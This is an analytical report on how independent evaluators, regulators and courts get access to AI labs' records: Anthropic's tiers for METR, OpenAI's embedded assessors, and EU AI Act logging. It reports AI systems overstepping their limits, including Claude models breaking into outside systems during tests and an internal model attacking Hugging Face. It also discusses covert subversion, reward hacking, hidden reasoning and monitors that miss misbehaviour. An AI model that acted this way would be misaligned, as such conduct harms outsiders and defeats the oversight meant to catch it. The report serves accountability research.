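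The safest response for an employee is to answer only the question asked. That would have hurt this investigation, because outsiders who don't know how a company stores its records can't always tell which question to ask. The published access schemes offer little help. Even the legal protection that Hurel and colleagues recommend is for good-faith research, with no mention of the staff who assist it. An access agreement could also name the employees who may speak to investigators, list the subjects they may discuss, and give them someone to consult when they are unsure whether to answer. The company could still discipline anyone who went beyond those limits, and everyone involved would know them in advance.

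## Anthropic's three tiers of access for independent evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic announced three tiers of access for independent evaluators and gave six METR employees the highest. METR had been reading confidential Anthropic documents for more than a year before any of its staff moved into the company's offices. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. It publishes these reports with some passages removed, but METR reviews the full versions.

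### METR's reviews of the risk reports

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the danger that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might commit sabotage on its own initiative. It rated the risk of this contributing to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's capability thresholds. Anthropic staff also answered questions in writing and on calls.

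METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm. One was that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. METR planned to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence. A reader of the public version could not have noticed the error.

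METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. For instance, it attributed its statement about training pressure to "Anthropic's (nonpublic) responses to our assurance checklist". It also wrote that its agreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.1 was based on redacted information. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they cannot judge how good the hidden evidence is.

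METR judged the redactions by their extent, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between commercial interests and transparency, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found them small and reasonable. They covered details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4, but it kept the figure private. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

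Counting redactions can mislead readers about how much evidence is hidden. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate.

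### From Amodei's pledge to the announcement

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry to slow down. He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The industry still has no common standard for what an evaluator should see or how it should report. 春夏冬 (2026) points out in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that this leaves the terms to each company's contracts.

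Publication was the difficult part of those contracts. Reuters reported in the week of the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. In a follow-up story on CNA, a person familiar with past dealings said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Another said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR published its proposed terms on 14 October, and Anthropic announced its scheme the next day.

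### What each tier opens

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants outsiders to see more than it publishes. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows it to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. The tiers divide both the information and the right to publish:

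| Tier | Holder | What it opens | Approval needed to publish? | What Anthropic may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Whatever Anthropic decides a narrow investigation needs | Yes | In effect anything, since it can refuse approval |
| 2 | No holder named | More than Tier 1 | No | Information in predefined categories; the evaluator may dispute the removal publicly |
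| 3 | Six METR employees | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can use | No | Much the same as in Tier 2 |

Even narrow access can involve a lot of material. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unedited chapter on chemical and biological risks and 110 pages of supplementary material for a pilot review, then answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio published the review in July 2026 and agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe with known weapons was very small but not negligible. Anthropic could have blocked the review, so the favourable verdict carries less weight than it would if SecureBio had been free to publish an unfavourable one. SecureBio is now reviewing the same chapter of the August 2026 report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it broader rights.

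Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's tasks are to test models and their safeguards, including by attacking them, and to assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic presented the partnership in September as a step towards embedded evaluation. In October it said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

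The six METR employees have company computers, desks and access to internal tools. They work under an enforceable contract and are kept separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. This is clearer guidance than OpenAI's employees had after the three dismissals, although Anthropic's staff might still be unsure which subjects are excluded.

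### The exclusions and the right to object

Anthropic keeps a small number of defined categories closed even to Tier 3. Its examples are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

Legally privileged information is mainly confidential communication between a company and its lawyers. The exclusion is ordinary, but it could matter after an incident. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a security breach, which can make the resulting report privileged. If Anthropic did this, METR might not be able to read the fullest account of what went wrong.

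Anthropic withholds architecture details from evaluators because they also work with its competitors. It considers a leak of these details especially risky and thinks they usually have little relevance to risk assessment. When they are relevant, Anthropic can share them after explicit internal approval. METR may need that exception fairly often. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not perform unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens, which depends partly on architecture. OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra raised the same concern.

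Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. But it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information, and may describe the access it actually received.

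The right to object is most useful when a redaction hides bad news. METR could tell readers that an important conclusion depended on a passage it believed Anthropic should have let it publish. Anthropic would then have to defend its decision, though readers still couldn't judge the dispute for themselves.

### What METR can learn about Claude in public use

Excluding customer data leaves out much of the monitoring data from a deployed model. Neither the Reuters story nor 春夏冬's article defines customer data, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers statistics and alerts derived from conversations. The table separates what Anthropic has stated from what seems to follow.

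| Material | METR's access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data, which would include their conversations and tool-call logs | Closed | Stated |
| The training process and the working of safeguards | Open | Stated |
| Records of incidents | Probably open, without customers' details | Inferred from METR's right to publish on incidents |
| Sessions in which Anthropic's own staff use Claude | Probably open | Inferred, since employees are not customers |
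| Monitors' thresholds and error rates in tests | Probably open | Inferred, since these describe Anthropic's systems |
| Clusters of conversations from Clio | Uncertain | Inferred; Anthropic has published such summaries |
| A customer's conversation that a monitor flagged | Probably closed | Inferred, since the text comes from a customer |

METR could therefore study how Claude behaves inside Anthropic and whether the monitors catch misbehaviour in tests. It probably couldn't check whether an alert about a particular customer was correct, or search customers' sessions for cases the monitors had missed. It also couldn't see much of the software that customers build around Claude. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effects of such software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to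 Internal AI Tools* (2026).

If Anthropic had developed the agent that misdirected the bridge tender, METR's team could perhaps read the incident record but not the stranger's email. The team could ask an engineer how many other customers had received the same instruction. If Anthropic did not treat that count as customer data, the engineer might run the query and report the count without showing anyone's emails. METR would then have to trust the count or find a way to check the query.

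This gap affects a kind of evidence METR has used before. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Outsiders would probably hear about a major incident, but they would be much less likely to hear about an agent that quietly exceeded its instructions. The evidence of that would mostly be in customers' logs. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic work harder to collect incidents and share them with reviewers, so that Anthropic's claims to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing.

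Internal records can still reveal a lot. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had to assemble records for someone else, and it did so before METR had read them. OpenAI's investigators had a similar experience when they asked for the transcripts missing from their dataset.

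### Objections to the scheme

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some of the material unreviewed. The volume of transcripts supports his view, since six people would have needed nearly 13 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million transcripts from Anthropic's search at a minute each.

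Anthropic couldn't have read all the records either, so it used Claude. METR's team can also use AI to read records, and with employee-like access it should be able to choose its own samples, unlike the investigators at OpenAI. But AI readers make mistakes, and using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude would raise the same worry as using GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's logs. Anthropic eventually wants several Tier 3 evaluators, each publishing its own analysis. Krell's test is whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

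Experts quoted by Reuters worry about reviewers' independence because the companies choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR has some claim to meet this definition. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for an assessment it carried out at Anthropic between August and October 2026, although it accepted free tokens. Anthropic is discussing with METR and other nonprofits whether they could pay for some trials of embedded evaluation themselves.

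Faculty is a harder case, because Anthropic pays for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says that the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with several contributors, and that neither source exists yet. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Even with public funding, a company that chose its evaluators could replace a critical one with a more agreeable one. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in print, which is some evidence that the risk of being replaced hasn't made it timid so far.

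Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The examiners learn about a bank's risks and can warn of them before they threaten the public. However, bank examiners have a legal right to inspect records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct. METR has only the rights in its contract, and Anthropic decided which subjects to exclude. Krell adds that large banks get rotating teams that follow procedures established over decades.

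Anthropic says it is acting voluntarily and thinks every frontier AI company should do the same. METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' findings about individual banks are usually confidential. METR can therefore warn the public about a danger at Anthropic, but it can't order the company to fix it.

### METR's publications since the announcement

METR published three assessments of Anthropic in the following three weeks, but none of them under the Tier 3 terms.

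On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. The reviewers had begun before the announcement and worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The private version included past examples of worrying behaviour and the monitors' responses to them. After reading these, the reviewers judged the risk of sabotage to safety research to be higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version had led them to expect. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the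 items it had redacted and test its whole monitoring system by having people try to evade it. A small amount of monitoring data changed the outside reviewers' assessment, and no customer data seems to have been necessary.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

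Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

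The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. The public version of that report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

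Under Tier 3, Anthropic could no longer remove information just because it was non-public. But it treats details of computing power and training as commercial secrets, and it decides what falls into the redaction categories, so it could probably still have removed much of the evidence missing from the November assessment.

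## OpenAI's scoped access for four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its tiers, OpenAI said it had signed agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that builds tools for interpreting what happens inside a model.

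Anthropic's highest tier is broad, with a few exclusions. OpenAI instead settles on a question for each assessor and grants the access it thinks that question requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this access may include checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the staff responsible.

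Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests included deception, long autonomous tasks and cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Before a model's release, these tests showed what it could do. The embedded assessors can also ask how OpenAI trained a model and how it behaved when the company's own staff used it.

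OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but under pressure. It presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. At about the same time, California sued the company over a series of incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general counted 80 of them.

### What each assessor will study

METR's question is about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Transluce's question includes reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In the table, a dash means a term is unclear, and "probably" marks an inference from the assessor's task.

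| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do a model's internals reveal about faults that arise in training? |
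| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | A team that OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, with checkpoints | Checkpoints from that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Internal models |
| Reasoning text | Probably, since one of its claims concerns reasoning | Probably, within the run's transcripts | Raw chain of thought | — |
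| Monitoring records and flags | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Misalignment-monitoring records for that run | None listed | — |
| Source of the records | Training, tests and internal use | One training run and its tests | Earlier training and test runs | Training runs |
| Contact with employees | Approved contacts; others on request | — | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | — |
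| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | — | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work proceeds |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests and simulated attacks do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

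The claim about internal use will be the hardest to establish, because one overlooked session could make it false. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Apollo will also need sessions that no monitor flagged, because monitors can miss things. Even a complete set of transcripts would help less if a model could plan subversion without writing anything down. The claim about detectable reasoning is therefore especially important, and GPT-6 Astra's short or empty chains of thought give Apollo a reason to doubt it.

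METR will be looking for cases that the monitors missed. OpenAI allows it to sample transcripts from the training run as well as the monitoring records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the run produced 10 million transcripts and the monitors flagged 2,000. If METR read 3,000 unflagged transcripts at random and found nothing wrong, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged ones contained misbehaviour. The monitors could still have missed up to about 10,000 cases, five times as many as they flagged.

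METR therefore needs to search for particular kinds of misbehaviour as well as sample at random. OpenAI says METR would set its own priorities within the chosen run, refine its searches and conduct elicitation experiments. In these experiments, researchers try to provoke the misbehaviour in a saved copy of the model. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the company's monitors.

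OpenAI also uses the records METR will see in its training decisions. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how often its monitors flag misalignment at each step of reinforcement learning, and uses the results in deciding whether to continue or change the training. If the monitors miss a growing problem, OpenAI may continue a run it would otherwise have changed.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests more than the models. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model conceals the obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task. An assessor with transcripts from earlier training runs could look for kinds of deception that this test doesn't measure. Transluce also gets safety-case documents and can run some of its own tests on the models.

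Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. It will analyze models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This is a notable extension of access, since as of January outside evaluators had not piloted anything similar on a closed model. But Goodfire's success depends partly on being useful to OpenAI, the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

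Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of other evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The letter came before OpenAI's announcement, so it was not a response to Goodfire's appointment. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations.

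### No records from public use

OpenAI has promised records from training, tests and use inside the company, but none from its customers. It says this first phase is about models during training and internal use, and that other assessments can deal with models the public uses.

This spares the assessors from reading private conversations and makes wide access to transcripts easier to justify. It also means they can't check how well their findings apply to public use. OpenAI's own research suggests this matters. *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers, who might have expected better behaviour under test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were more informative about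 which model was safer than about how often it would misbehave.

An assessor with only test transcripts could therefore overestimate a problem as well as miss one. If OpenAI had developed the agent that misdirected the bridge tender, none of the four assessors would have a right to see the log of that email. Transluce might discover that OpenAI's tests never included a stranger's message about a change of address. Finding this gap would help prevent similar mistakes, but it wouldn't show how many customers had already lost files.

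### Working inside the company

Transluce, whose terms are the most detailed, will work in OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Some screening is reasonable when people will be reading unreleased models' reasoning. But screening could also let a company keep out a researcher it found too critical, though there is no sign that OpenAI has done so. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, which usually require people to wait before taking a job where they could use what they learned. There is a real risk that assessors could use what they learn at OpenAI in work for a competitor, since METR, for one, also works inside Anthropic.

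Transluce can ask for more access as its work develops, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern directly to the committee if the usual route isn't enough.

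The committee is independent of the managers who run the assessments, according to Transluce, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. An appeal also takes time. Six weeks from early December would run into mid-January, across the end-of-year holidays. If an appeal took two weeks, Transluce would have only four weeks left to use whatever it won, even if it had made the request on the first day.

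### When employees tell an assessor something

Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can ask to speak to others. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

A further rule, company attestation, applies to what Apollo learns in these conversations. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for three days in October, for example, Apollo can't publish the remark. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

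The rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken or can describe projects they know only second-hand, while the company is responsible for the accuracy of its formal statements. The rule also lets Apollo listen to rumours without the risk of publishing them as fact.

However, to get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably work out who had mentioned it. Employees may prefer to say nothing after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in the autumn. Apollo could protect a source by checking the records first, if it has access to the right ones.

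The approved list helps staff because those on it know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. It is less clear whether the list would protect an employee who said too much when answering a question.

### Redactions and the bar on internal-only models

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is wide, because most of what Transluce learns inside the company will be non-public. Anthropic's upper two tiers, by contrast, limit redactions to predefined categories.

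Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful when OpenAI has no other reason to object. It is harder to apply when a finding is both embarrassing and confidential, as a serious failure in training probably would be, because Apollo would then have to judge OpenAI's motive.

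Both assessors can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee, so a small group with authority inside OpenAI can compare it with the public text.

OpenAI will also have time to act on findings before the public reads them. It asked for this in September in a set of principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and its November protocols include disclosure periods. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, but there is less reason for one if the finding is only that a test was badly designed.

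The strictest limit applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may examine at least one but may not publish any results about it. For example, if Transluce found that a released model deceived its user in 1% of test sessions and an internal-only model did so in 10%, the committee would learn both figures, but the public would learn only the figure for the released model.

OpenAI has some grounds for this rule. Results for an unreleased model could reveal the company's progress to competitors, and the model may change before anyone outside can use it. But the attack on Hugging Face, which an internal model mostly carried out, showed that such models can harm outsiders. Under Transluce's terms, the public could not read its findings on such a model unless the restriction ended. It isn't clear whether the restriction would end if OpenAI later released the model.

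### Short of employee-like access

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Transluce's statement is stronger evidence than an outside critic's opinion, since it negotiated the terms and has little reason to understate its access.

The programme also falls short of what METR proposed in October 2026 for assessing alignment. METR wanted to establish the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. It wrote that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

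The training code and simulation tools would let METR test explanations for a model's misbehaviour. With the code, METR could check whether OpenAI had rewarded a behaviour by mistake. With the tools, it could put a saved model back in the situation where the model had misbehaved, change one detail, and see whether the model misbehaved again.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the proposal. The assessment is limited to one training run, and METR gets only the access that it and OpenAI agree on. That access may include source code, which OpenAI says it can share, but METR has no general right to it.

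Even so, the programme lets assessors study the role of training in causing misbehaviour, which OpenAI had put off limits to the Hugging Face investigators. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged subversion, and METR will examine the largest run directly.

Another useful comparison is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It recommends that assessments start with three areas: monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

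OpenAI's programme covers alignment and monitoring, but none of its four main questions is about agents' permissions, a surprising gap after the Hugging Face incident. Apollo's engagement is fixed at four months and Transluce's at six weeks, although OpenAI plans longer ones.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks such conversations matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

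Von Arx also objected that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service its staff use. Messages can show what employees knew and when, which a model's transcripts can't. An assessor who didn't know whom to ask could search the messages and might still find an early warning like the one OpenAI's staff set aside before the attack on Hugging Face.

A company's messages also contain personnel disputes, legal advice and business plans that have nothing to do with safety. The principle of least privilege would support letting assessors search selected channels over a limited period rather than the whole system, but it gives less support to banning such searches completely.

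Mother Jones is more critical, arguing that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of its scope and sets different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The article also says that Transluce may speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, but Transluce's announcement mentions approval only for Transluce's own team. The main objection doesn't depend on that detail, since Transluce confirms that OpenAI decides on requests for more access.

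OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standard yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that attestation gives them a way to use what they learn informally.

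The lack of a standard explains why the terms differ, but not why they are narrower than Altman's pledge, since there was no standard when he made it either. The promise of deeper access is more persuasive for Transluce, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. They had not settled the terms of that assessment when Transluce announced the pilot.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but thinks the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge, and hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman described. He wrote this on 28 November, before Transluce's team had begun work.

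### Publishing what OpenAI refused

Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant more access. If Transluce asks for transcripts from six tests of manipulation and gets four, for example, it can say so in its report, and readers will know to put less trust in a favourable verdict on manipulation. Customers, journalists and regulators can then ask OpenAI about the other two tests.

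The list would also help other evaluators. If several assessors reported being refused the same kind of record, they could ask for it together or argue that a future standard should include it. A company that had to explain each refusal in public would probably withhold only material it needed to protect.

But OpenAI can still refuse, and a reader can't tell whether the two missing tests contained a trade secret or bad results. OpenAI's right to request redactions may also weaken the list. If the subject of a test is non-public information, OpenAI could ask Transluce to describe it as "a further set of evaluations". Transluce could object and appeal, but it might have to publish the vague description in the meantime.

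A list of refusals also doesn't help with internal-only models. If OpenAI grants Transluce everything it asks for on such a model, the list will show no refusals, but the public will still see no results.

Transluce hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, which OpenAI can refuse. Although Transluce takes no payment, the prospect of better access could make it reluctant to press a dispute. Concern about future invitations had already affected some of the Hugging Face investigators' decisions. Routinely publishing every refusal should reduce this problem, because reporting one would then be less of an accusation.

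The most serious limitation is that an assessor can report a refusal only if it knows what to request. Without the agents' message board, the Hugging Face investigators wouldn't have known to ask for the missing transcripts, so a list of refused requests would have been empty.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving each assessor an inventory of the records it holds on the assessor's question. The inventory would need to list only the type of record, the dates and the number of entries, so it would reveal much less than the records themselves. Transluce could then report what share of all the relevant transcripts it had seen, counting those it had no time to request as unseen.

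## Access compelled by law: EU regulators and a US court order

Regulators and courts can fine a company that refuses them access, while refusing an outside assessor risks some embarrassment. The EU's AI Act lets regulators demand logs, documents, source code and the models themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has opened its customers' records to embedded evaluators, but newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York won a court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

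### Logs of high-risk systems

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that others can trace how it worked. The article doesn't specify whether a model's chain of thought counts as an event, and a provider could argue that it doesn't.

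The original text of the Act, reproduced in the policy archive ETO AGORA, requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise (Article 19). It also requires the provider to give a competent authority access to the logs on a "reasoned request", meaning one that explains why the authority wants them (Article 21). Datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

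Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which providers often store conversations, but it can be too short for complaints that arise late. Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant in January, and she learns in September that it may have discriminated against her. The provider may lawfully have deleted the log of her case in July, though it must still have the technical documentation, which Article 18 requires it to keep for ten years after the system goes on the market.

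Both log duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a deployer runs the system on its own servers, or has a zero-retention agreement, the provider may have no logs to hand over, and the authority will have to seek them from the deployer.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were late. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

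Systems already on the market at the starting date may be exempt for longer, because the rules will cover them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Selling further units of the same type and model doesn't count as a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Other providers could keep the exemption for years by leaving an old system alone, but would probably lose it quickly if they regularly replaced the model inside their product.

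### Documents first, source code later

National market surveillance authorities, which check products sold in the EU, can also see more than the logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. The access must be relevant and limited to what their tasks require. They can get it remotely, for example through an API, subject to security safeguards.

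Source code is harder to obtain. An authority must make a reasoned request, and the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

This rule puts the principle of least privilege into law. If the recruitment system's test data show that it rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the authority can act on that without seeing the code. If the data look fair but the live system's decisions don't, the code may be the only place left to look for the cause. The rule is based on the assumption that code is the most sensitive material. But exposing the training data and logs would probably harm applicants more, and an authority can get those more easily.

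Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, have a separate route. Under the Digital Omnibus, they ask the market surveillance authority for information or documents that the Act requires, and the authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. An equality regulator therefore depends on the authority to frame the request well, although it keeps any power under other laws to approach the company directly.

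### Requests and evaluations for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office, and its powers over them have applied since 2 August 2026.

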